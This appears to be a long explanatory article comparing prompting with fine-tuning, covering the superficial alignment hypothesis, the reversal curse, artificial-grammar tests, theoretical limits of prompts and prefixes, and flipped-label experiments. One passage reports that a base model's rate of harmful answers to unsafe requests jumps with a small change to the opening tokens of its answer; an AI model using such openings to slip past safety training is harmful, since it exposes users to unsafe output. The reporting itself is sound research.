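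Against text-davinci-003, Mistral-7b won 43.3% of comparisons without demonstrations and 62.0% with demonstrations throughout. Removing the demonstrations after ten tokens raised this to 62.8%, and adding the saved vectors raised it to 66.4%. PICA also generated long answers about five times as fast as ordinary prompting, in a test that used no other methods to speed up generation. However, it often failed on requests for lists, apparently because the model needs guidance again at the start of each item.

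### Tests on newer base models

All the base models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tested Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two newer families whose developers have also published the training data. They first made the hypothesis precise. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the remaining complexity is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

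$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \big\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\big\}$$

The program can contain a compressed prompt, training data or the weights of an adapter. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many otherwise complex tasks solvable with a short program. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find, which give an upper limit on that length.

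A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. None of the pretrained models had scored above 29.6% without help. For following exact instructions, the best results required programs of over a megabyte. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, including URIAL, but brought only modest gains. Longer programs, which contained training data or adapter weights, did better.

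Alignment training greatly reduced the length of the demonstrations required. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics, while after training, anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. That training had included practice data for both the mathematics and the instruction tests, which may explain part of the reduction. Alignment training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following exact instructions.

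Sometimes a much smaller intervention than a demonstration is enough. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set only the first two tokens of the answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with a blank line and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning made these openings much more common.

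The effect of starting with "Okay" depends on the training data. After the first stage of pretraining, Olmo goes through mid-training. The data for this stage included worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of these texts began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the stage on a smaller scale. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then led to 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4%. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its training data contained less reasoning of this kind.

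Instruction training can also make a model better at using demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on detecting illegal advertising, with 32 demonstrations each. In all three families, the instruction-trained version did better than the base version.

### How much is brought out and how much is taught

When a model solves competition problems after a two-token prompt, or answers thousands of questions well after three demonstrations, it must already have had most of what it needed, because the prompts are too short to contain the method or the facts. On this evidence, the hypothesis is partly right, in that pretraining supplies the knowledge, the ability to write in an assistant's style and, in some newer models, a good deal of mathematical reasoning.

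A prompt's failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than its success is that the model has it. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved second-turn answers, so the base model must already have had some ability to hold a conversation that the demonstrations failed to bring out. Following exact instructions looks more like something that models have to be taught. Fine-tuning Llama-2-70B on 1,000 examples helped no more than URIAL did, whereas fine-tuning it on 56,000 brought it close to the chat model. The two datasets also differed in kind, so the number of examples may not be the only reason.

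The experiment with "chicken" complicates the question for newer models. If developers put worked reasoning into a base model's training data, a short prompt can bring it out later, but the developers still taught the model to reason that way. The original hypothesis contrasted pretraining on general text with a separate alignment stage, and the boundary between them is no longer clear.

Alignment training makes a behaviour more dependable even when the base model already has it, and this may matter most for safety. Lin and colleagues brought Llama-2-7b's safety score to 4.29 with three demonstrations. Liu and colleagues, using different demonstrations and a different judge, got only 1.98 from ordinary prompting and 2.09 from PICA. The chat model scored 5.00 in both studies. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests when its answer began with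 a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", but to 42.4% when it began with "Okay" and a comma.

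## Whether models generalise better from context or from training

Models usually draw conclusions from new facts more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when the models have been fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning tends to do better at learning a pattern from many examples and applying it to more cases of the same kind. Neither result holds for every model, and the design of many comparisons has favoured one method.

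Generalisation is performance on cases that were not among the examples. New cases are within the training distribution if they come from the same source as the examples, and beyond it if they differ systematically. If the examples are the four quiz questions, another obscure question about an English market town would be within the distribution, and one about chemistry would be beyond it.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

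Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning. First, the task must be precisely defined and new to the model, because a model pretrained on the test questions would have an advantage. Second, both methods must get the same examples and similar effort to find good settings, such as the number of passes that fine-tuning makes over the data. Third, the score must mean the same thing for both methods.

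The usual measure, loss on correct answers, fails the last condition because either method can lower the loss on anything that resembles the examples, including wrong answers. It is safer to check whether the model gives right answers a higher probability than wrong ones in the same setup.

Many comparisons fall short of this standard. The comparison that put T0 ahead of GPT-3 used two different models. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, found that models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters picked up implicit patterns much better from demonstrations than from fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used thousands of times as many examples. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning made only one pass over the data.

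In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by contrast, GPT-3.5 generalised better from fine-tuning than from examples in its prompt on every task. The tasks required it to infer hidden structure, such as what an unnamed function does, from scattered examples. However, fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, while the prompts held at most 200, and the model could not reason step by step about the examples in its prompt.

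### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on a new fact, such as "Hannah Pryce painted the sign of the Fleece inn", may be able to say what Hannah Pryce painted but not who painted the sign. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A".

They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. For comparison, they put a statement in the prompt of the original model, after three demonstrations of reversing a fact, and asked for it in the other order. These are the results for the largest GPT-3:

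| Order of the statement | After training, same order | After training, reversed | In the prompt, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50% is low partly because an answer had to match a long description exactly. After training on facts with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and training on a version of the dataset with 40,000 documents didn't help either.

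The reversal curse also affects instructions in training data. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on lines of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and the models gave the specified answer more than 80% of the time. When the lines instead read "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*", accuracy was below 7%. Training a model on written rules could therefore fail to change its behaviour just because of the order of the words in those rules.

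The training loss seems to be the cause. When a model trains on the sentence about Hannah Pryce, it learns to predict "Fleece" from text that contains her name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the sentence does not directly reinforce predicting her name from text that contains "Fleece". In a prompt, the whole sentence comes before the question, so attention can draw on both names, whichever one the question mentions.

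Berglund and colleagues trained a soft prompt for Llama-7B on one of the facts without changing the model's weights, and the model still failed in reverse. So the problem depends on whether the model can read the fact as text or has to learn it by gradient descent.

Newer models still have the problem, but changes to training can reduce it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-3 4B left accuracy on reversed facts near zero. They also trained the model to fill in gaps by showing it each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on the invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy was 0% if the hidden words never included the name that answered the reversed question. The model's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse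 remained far apart, which suggests that it had stored them as two separate facts.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a model to answer some reversed questions without training it on the reversed facts. They randomly paired names into 100 couples and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on statements such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", and on statements that add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%. It reached nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The reversal curse is therefore not an absolute limit of training, but avoiding it takes deliberate work that is unnecessary when the facts are in the prompt.

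### Whole datasets in the prompt

In Berglund and colleagues' prompts, the relevant fact came just before the question, which gave prompting an advantage. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash an entire dataset, either in its prompt or as training data. They used the invented celebrities and several new datasets, mostly made of nonsense words so that pretraining could not help. To score the model, they checked which of several candidate answers it assigned the highest probability.

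| Training text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, name first | Choose the name from the description | Context near perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? | Context ahead by a smaller margin |
| "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How are troff and yomp related? | Context far ahead |
| Articles about 110 linked categories | Reversals and syllogisms | Context moderately ahead |
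| The same articles | Categories for which the text gives only the parent category | Almost no difference |

On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. It did better on reversals in the linked categories, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. For example, if the training text includes the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact makes it easier to conclude that an eagle is a bird.

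The last row of the table shows a limit of both methods. If the articles say only that gruds are abmes and, elsewhere, that abmes are rony, it follows that gruds are rony. But the model rarely had enough other clues to choose that answer reliably, even with the articles in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the training data. Before fine-tuning, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also put each document in a prompt with the rest of the dataset and had the model write out what followed from the combined text. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences brought performance close to that of in-context learning on the celebrity test and above it in many of the other tests. Fine-tuning on the original text alone had not made these implicit conclusions available.

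Other research suggests that a model can store a fact in its weights without being able to use it freely. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls this the Knowing–Using Gap, and reports that moving an internal vector from one layer to another can produce the right answer. According to *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), the context in which a model learns a fact affects how it can retrieve that fact later. *Latent learning* (2025) compares learning in the weights to the brain's slower learning, and suggests that a separate memory of past experiences makes it possible to use those experiences more flexibly. For a language model, that would mean finding the relevant text and putting it back in the prompt.

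Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model family. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some tests, including syllogisms. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, in-context performance fell considerably. For the largest datasets, the two methods also received different amounts of data. The prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because more text made the model perform worse, although many of the omitted documents repeated the same facts.

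### Learning an artificial grammar

Ghosh and colleagues compared the methods on patterns instead of facts. They used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of symbols. A tiny one looks like this:

$$S \to PQ \mid QP \qquad\quad P \to 3\,1 \mid 1\,2\,3 \qquad\quad Q \to 6\,5 \mid 6\,4\,5$$

The vertical bar means "or", and each option has a probability of one half. Each string starts as $S$, which becomes $PQ$ or $QP$, and each of those letters then becomes one of its options. This grammar allows eight strings, including 3165, 12365 and 645123. If those three are the examples, a model that has learned the rules should assign a higher probability to 31645, which is valid but new, than to 31642, which differs by one digit and breaks the rules.

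The score is the chance that a random valid string $s$ has a lower loss per token than a random invalid string $s'$:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5, and perfectly separating valid from invalid strings scores 1. For example, if two valid strings have losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and two invalid ones have losses of 0.8 and 1.2, the valid string has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Each comparison uses the same prompt and weights for both strings, so the score means the same thing for both methods.

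The $P$ and $Q$ rules above come from one of the real grammars, which has four levels of rules and produces strings of about 50 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open base models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for up to 50 passes over the strings and used the result from the best pass. They also tried repeating the examples in the prompt up to 16 times, but this only made the models perform worse. The invalid strings in the main test were one edit away from valid ones.

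With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context results varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the most that every model could fit in its context window, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 models to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually scored higher than in-context learning, and its lead grew as the number rose. Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B came close to their fine-tuned versions when learning in context.

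Larger models were often, but not always, better at learning in context. Mistral-7B did better than Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B did better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B. For the same grammar, in-context learning was worst when the strings consisted of tokens the model had barely seen in pretraining, while fine-tuning was much less affected. This fits with Lampinen and colleagues' results when they gave their celebrities nonsense names. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) had also found large differences between models on tests of English syntax. The pretraining data and the type of training explained more of these differences than size did, and models trained on code generalised better.

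To test generalisation beyond the training distribution, Ghosh and colleagues taught the models one grammar and then tested them on versions with one to five rules changed. In the tiny grammar, for instance, 123 might become 132. The two methods did about equally well, and both generalised only to the version with one changed rule. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend in-context learning for such cases because it leaves the model's general abilities intact.

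The tie did not extend to ordinary language either. In a further test, models judged whether one English sentence followed from another. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning, both on the kinds of text used for training and on other kinds. The dataset dates from 2018, so some models may have seen it in pretraining, and the kinds of text may differ too little to count as a real change of distribution.

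The grammar study meets the conditions for a fair comparison better than most, but not completely. It used one learning rate for each model family without searching extensively for the best one, and it did not equalise computation. It also left out LoRA, instruction-trained models and models with more than 13 billion parameters.

### Why the results differ

The studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test different kinds of generalisation. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested questions whose answers follow from a training sentence, such as "Who painted the sign of the Fleece?" Ghosh and colleagues tested new strings from the same grammar, which are further examples of a pattern, and strings from an altered grammar. Strings from an altered grammar do not follow from the examples and may even break the rules those examples illustrate, so a model that had learned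 the original grammar perfectly could still do badly on them.

The number of examples also matters. Lampinen and colleagues invented a mathematical operation that, among other changes, turns $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep". In-context learning did better with few examples, but its score barely changed as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning's score rose steadily. The task requires applying a pattern rather than reasoning from a fact, and the result is closer to what Ghosh and colleagues found.

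The choice of model can change the result too. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a capable commercial model trained to follow instructions, while many of the base models in the grammar study were small and weak at in-context learning. Fine-tuning results can also depend on which pretraining checkpoint is used. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same training on insecure code made some checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. A comparison on a single model may therefore be weak evidence about other models.

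The research on facts applies most directly to new information that a model must use in many ways, such as a change to a company's refund policy. A customer might ask what the policy is, whether a particular purchase qualifies, or which purchases qualify. The model is more likely to answer all three correctly if the policy is in its prompt rather than in its fine-tuning data. The research on grammars applies to behaviour with a fixed pattern and plenty of examples, such as writing every reply in an unusual format. Fine-tuning is probably more dependable for that kind of behaviour.

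Neither study tested a general tendency such as admitting ignorance. To answer the four quiz questions, the model has to judge what it knows rather than draw a conclusion from given facts or follow a pattern in the text. The closest evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning on single questions and answers generalised to follow-up questions better than demonstrations in the prompt did, but under both methods, harmful examples have led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

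### Training on rules instead of examples

All these comparisons depend on what the training data looks like, and the data can describe a behaviour instead of showing it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure by training on its instructions alone. They generated short Python functions that do arithmetic and gave each an invented name. Training had two stages:

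1. The model trained on the code of 100 functions, together with worked examples of what each one does.
2. It then trained on the code of 100 other functions, with no examples.

Qwen3-14B gave the correct results for functions from the second group 37% of the time, up from zero before training. Either training stage alone achieved little. After the first stage, training on the code of one function worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of it. This saves fewer examples than it seems to, because the first stage needed 30 examples for each of its 100 functions.

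Instructions also helped to correct for unrepresentative examples. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When most of the examples used a few shifts, the model did worse on the others. Training on the ciphers' code made it more consistent across shifts, and combining the code with the skewed examples worked best. The same combination may be worth trying in a prompt, where a few demonstrations can easily be unrepresentative, but this experiment did not test that. Putting the instructions in the prompt was still more reliable than training on them, as it was for the invented celebrities.

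## What a prompt cannot make a model do

A prompt can fail to change a model's behaviour for two reasons. Either the model cannot produce the desired behaviour with its current weights, whatever the prompt, or it can but is much more likely to produce another. Theory and small experiments show that both limits exist, but not where they lie for the largest models.

A model that guesses can write "I don't know", but it is more likely to supply a name. If nothing in its training data recorded who painted an inn's sign in 1820, demonstrations about other inns won't make it name the painter, except by luck. Someone would have to put the name in the prompt or train it into the weights.

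In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, this is the difference between a prior probability of zero and a very small one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero, while a small one can grow quickly. If the probability of a careful quiz started at one in a million instead of 10%, and each "I don't know" still multiplied the odds by eight, six demonstrations would raise the probability to 21% and a seventh to 68%. Real models respond less and less to each further example, so they would need more demonstrations.

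### One coin and two coins

The coin-flip experiments of Genewein and colleagues, in which a soft prompt did better than any text prompt of the same length, also show the first limit. The networks were a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network. In pretraining, each sequence of 100 flips came from one coin, and every bias (probability of heads) from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, an ideal predictor for such data gives the next head a probability of

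$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The first target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2. After a prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads, the predictor gives heads a probability of $20/100$, which is exactly right. A prompt of three tails also gives $1/5$, but one more head would then raise the prediction to 0.33, compared with only 0.208 after the long prompt. A long enough prompt with about a fifth heads therefore brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the ideal one for this coin. The same holds for any single task that pretraining covered, provided the prompt can be long enough. In the experiments, six trained vectors reached the optimum, while a prompt of six flips was too short to do so.

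For the second target, each new sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, chosen with equal probability. An ideal predictor for this mixture soon identifies the coin. A head is four times as likely from the 0.8 coin as from the other, so each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. The table compares the ideal predictor's predictions with those the formula gives for a predictor pretrained on coins of every bias.

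| Flips of the new coin so far | Ideal for the mixture | No prompt | Prompt of 98 flips, 49 heads | Prompt of 98 flips, 19 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| One head | 68% | 67% | 50% | 21% |
| Three heads | 79% | 80% | 51% | 22% |
| Eight heads, two tails | 80% | 75% | 53% | 25% |

Both prompts make the predictions worse. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the predictor treats the new coin as fair and hardly adjusts to its flips. After flips from the 0.2 coin, it treats every coin as if it were that one.

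The reason is that after $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the predictor assigns each possible bias $b$ a probability proportional to $b^k(1-b)^{n-k}$. This curve has a single peak at $k/n$, while the mixture has two, at 0.2 and 0.8. Any prompt also narrows the predictor's distribution, which should instead widen slightly, from its initial variance of 0.083 to the mixture's 0.09. After $n$ flips, the predictor's variance is at most $1/(4(n+3))$, which is 0.028 for six flips.

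The experiments agreed with the calculation. No prompt of six flips reached the optimum for the mixture, and neither did soft prompts of six or 25 vectors, although soft prompts were better than no prompt. The theory doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because trained vectors are not coin flips, so their failure adds to what the theory showed. Full fine-tuning succeeded on both networks, and LoRA succeeded on the transformer. These tuned networks still predicted well on sequences of 200 flips, although the tuning had used only 50. Other kinds of weight tuning did less well. Some versions of retraining only the input and output layers worked on the LSTM, but none worked on the transformer.

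The result depends on what the networks saw in pretraining. If they had seen only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal heads and tails would leave both possibilities open. Two peaks could also remain if pretraining had left out all biases between 1/3 and 2/3.

What a prompt can make a model do also depends on what the prompt can express. These networks read only heads and tails, so a prompt cannot tell them that the coin is one of two possible coins, though a language model could read a sentence saying so. Genewein and colleagues describe an artificial predictor that treats its prompt as a program, and a suitable prompt can make it predict according to any mixture. They also show that a predictor covering every computable process could imitate any one of those processes after the right prompt, though that prompt might have to be very long.

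A prompt may fail to reach a target that is a mixture, and it may also fail when the task is unlike any in pretraining. For example, the ideal coin predictor only counts heads, so after 98 flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails, it still gives heads a 50% probability on the next flip. Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to say which tasks would be new in this sense for a large language model, because nobody knows its exact pretraining distribution and it can already carry out sophisticated procedures. Large models may also depart from the Bayesian ideal for other reasons, such as limited data or imperfect training.

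### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Other limits come from the structure of a transformer rather than from its training data. Dherin and colleagues proved that the effect of a prompt on a single prediction is equivalent to some change in the weights. However, some weight changes have no equivalent prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a one-layer transformer by constructing two input-output pairs that no prompt of any length can fit.

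Both inputs end in the same token, and the model computes the output in question at that token. The token's query is therefore the same in both cases, and the prompt contributes the same vector $p$. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the attention outputs for the two inputs without a prompt. With the prompt, they become

$$(1-\alpha_1)\,o_1 + \alpha_1\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\alpha_2)\,o_2 + \alpha_2\,p$$

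Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the shares of attention that go to the prompt. They can differ, but both are greater than zero.

In a simplified version with two entries per vector, suppose that $o_1$ is $(0,-1)$ and $o_2$ is $(0,-2)$, and that the right answers require $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. A prompt changes the first entries from zero to $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ times the first entry of $p$, so they always have the same sign, but the task needs one positive and one negative. Adding tokens to the prompt changes $p$ but cannot give the two entries opposite signs. Fine-tuning can produce the right answers because the feed-forward network after the attention step receives two different vectors and can learn to map them to different outputs.

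Wang, Chauhan and colleagues built three datasets of this kind, using vectors with ten entries. Beyond a certain length, extending a soft prompt stopped reducing the error. Fine-tuning the feed-forward network brought the error almost to zero, and so did a small LoRA update. The limit also applies to ordinary text prompts, because a soft prompt can imitate any text by using the vectors of the text's tokens.

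The proof assumes a single layer, and a feed-forward network in which only a few attention outputs could lead to any given final output. It also requires exact output vectors, whereas a language model only has to make the right token the most probable one. A weaker result holds for several layers. If any change in a block's input always produces a smaller change in its output, and this is true of every block in the network, no prompt can make two different inputs produce exactly the same output. Whether a network meets this condition depends partly on the size of the prompt's vectors. When the researchers trained soft prompts for LLaMA-7B, this size kept growing until the loss levelled off, which may be how training avoids the limit.

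However, the same paper also shows that prompts can make a purpose-built transformer approximate any function in a very broad class. The construction divides the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions between them. The weights store all of these functions, and the prompt selects one. The limits of prompting therefore depend on what a particular set of weights does with a prompt. Pretrained language models have many more layers than the network in the first proof, but nobody designed their weights to store functions for a prompt to select.

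### Whether a prompt can redirect attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) examined a similar limit in the attention scores. They studied prefix-tuning, a more powerful method than soft prompting that places trained vectors at the start of every layer's input. A prefix can do anything that text or a soft prompt can do, so any limit on prefixes also applies to text.

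Suppose that a model reads "The soup was cold and the waiter rude", and that one attention head gives "cold" 50% of its attention, "rude" 30% and the other words 20%. Then someone adds a prefix that takes 60% of the attention. The sentence now shares the remaining 40%, so "cold" gets 20%, "rude" 12% and the rest 8%. The proportions within the sentence are still 5 to 3 to 2. Each word's share is its own score divided by the total, in exponential form:

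$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\text{sentence}} e^{s} + \sum_{\text{prefix}} e^{s}}$$

The prefix adds to the denominator, which is the same for every word, but doesn't change the scores $s_j$. It can weaken the sentence's contribution and add a bias, but it can't make this head attend more to "rude" than to "cold". Fine-tuning can do this because it changes the matrices that produce the scores.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills from pretraining, or combine them to solve some similar new tasks, but cannot teach a task that needs a new attention pattern. Fine-tuning the same number of parameters could be enough to learn such a task, so the number of trained values does not explain the limit. In the abstract of their first version, they wrote that these methods "cannot" learn such tasks. They softened this to "may not be able to" in a later version,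 which Genewein and colleagues quote.

The caution is justified, because the argument holds exactly only while the vectors for the sentence are unchanged, as they are in the first layer. By the second layer, each word's vector includes the bias that the prefix added in the first, so its queries and keys can differ, and so can the proportions of attention.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this objection for deep models in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They compared the attention maps of two language models before and after prefix-tuning, counting only the attention between real tokens, and found that the pattern changed considerably. But the maps covered only the final layer and two input texts. They also measured how similar Qwen2.5-3B's internal vectors were before and after tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors and 0.80 with 64, compared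 with 0.998 after LoRA. These scores show that prefixes have large effects inside the model, but are only an indirect measure of attention.

Despite those large effects, prefix-tuning did not work well. After training on six examples from a task about dates, one for each possible answer, LLaMA2-7B-Chat was right 21.3% of the time with a prefix and 67.4% with LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues blame a trade-off in which a long prefix takes so much of the attention that the question has little influence, while a short prefix has little influence on a long input. When they moved the trained part out of the attention calculation, accuracy on the same task rose to 71.2%, but this made it an extra component inside the model rather than a prompt.

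On present evidence, fixed attention proportions limit very shallow transformers, but they have not been shown to limit deep ones. Experiments are still needed to find out how much prompts can rearrange attention in practice and whether that is enough for a new task.

### How much a text can specify

Prompts made of ordinary text have limits that trained vectors do not share, because the number of texts of a given length is finite. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several of these limits for transformers with any number of layers.

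One of the proofs is a counting argument. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, but only about $50{,}000^{10}$ prompts of up to ten tokens. After any one prompt, at most 100 answers can have a probability of 1% or more, since probabilities add up to one. Short prompts can therefore make only a tiny fraction of the possible answers likely. Most of the others are gibberish, which makes this limit less serious, but a short prompt still cannot make a model produce a large amount of arbitrary detail, such as a long list of random codes, unless the model already has it.

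Yu and colleagues also found that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has almost no effect on the average loss per token, because it influences the beginning of the answer more than the rest. When the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, an answer that is likely for one question is about as likely for any other question with the same length and last token. For some transformers, a prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's avoids both problems.

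These theorems hold for every fixed transformer, but the lengths at which the problems begin depend on the model, and the proofs do not give those lengths for any real one. They may be far longer than any practical prompt.

Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether any prompt within a length limit can reach a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Searches such as GEPA can still find good prompts, but a failed search does not prove that no prompt would have worked.

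### Flipped labels

The second limit, a strong prior, is easiest to see when demonstrations contradict the meaning of a word. Suppose a prompt labels every positive film review NEG and every negative one POS. The model can tell the two kinds of review apart and can write either label, so it only has to swap the labels to follow the demonstrations.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) summarises the earlier research. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels, while smaller ones could not. Kossen and colleagues (2023) concluded that demonstrations cannot fully overcome what a model learned about labels in pretraining. By Krishna Kumar's account, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that smaller models had trouble even with hundreds of examples.

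Bigelow and colleagues report a more hopeful result on the test that Agarwal and colleagues used, in which a model labels the sentiment of financial news. Their model learned to give flipped labels, though it needed many more demonstrations than it had needed to take on a personality trait. The formula they had fitted to personality traits also worked here, with a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and measured probabilities. This suggests that the model has a strong prior that demonstrations can gradually overcome, rather than a fixed limit.

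Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using one to eight demonstrations with either correct or flipped labels. Kumar presents the main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every case, as proof that these models cannot learn flipped labels, but the rate is zero by definition. It counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. For a negative review, the answer would have to be both NEG and POS. Even a model that flipped every label perfectly would therefore score zero.

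A more informative measure is how often the answers match the flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched them on 52.6% of the short film reviews in a dataset called SST-2, and on 51.6% of the longer reviews in another, IMDB. Guessing would give 50%. For tasks with two labels, the same measure for all eight models is simply 100% minus the accuracy in the paper:

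| Model | SST-2, no demonstrations | One flipped | Four flipped | Eight flipped | IMDB, eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.5% | 21.5% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.6% | 13.4% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.2% | 23.9% | 32.0% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.8% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 39.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2% | 7.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% | 34.1% |
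| Gemma-3-1B | 51.1% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.9% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.4% | 9.9% | 27.0% | 37.0% | 42.6% |

None of these models reliably followed the flipped labels after eight demonstrations. However, on SST-2 the figures rose in every model between one demonstration and eight, and they were still rising when the test stopped. For most of the models, then, the data do not support the paper's conclusion that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of a label. They show that eight examples are too few. (The IMDB column is less reliable, because the program cut prompts to 2,048 tokens and eight long reviews may not always have fitted.)

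A score near 50% could mean that the model applied the swap to half of the reviews or that it had become confused. Tasks with more than two labels help to distinguish these explanations. In one such task, the flipped demonstrations labelled each news topic as the next one, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8% of the time. The remaining 35.3% of its answers were neither, which points more to confusion than to a half-learned rule. Shifting four labels may be harder than swapping two.

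Demonstrations with flipped labels can even help a model give the true labels. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to judge whether two questions had the same meaning, it was right 40.6% of the time without demonstrations and 71.6% after eight flipped ones. It had evidently learned something useful about the task from the examples while mostly ignoring their labels.

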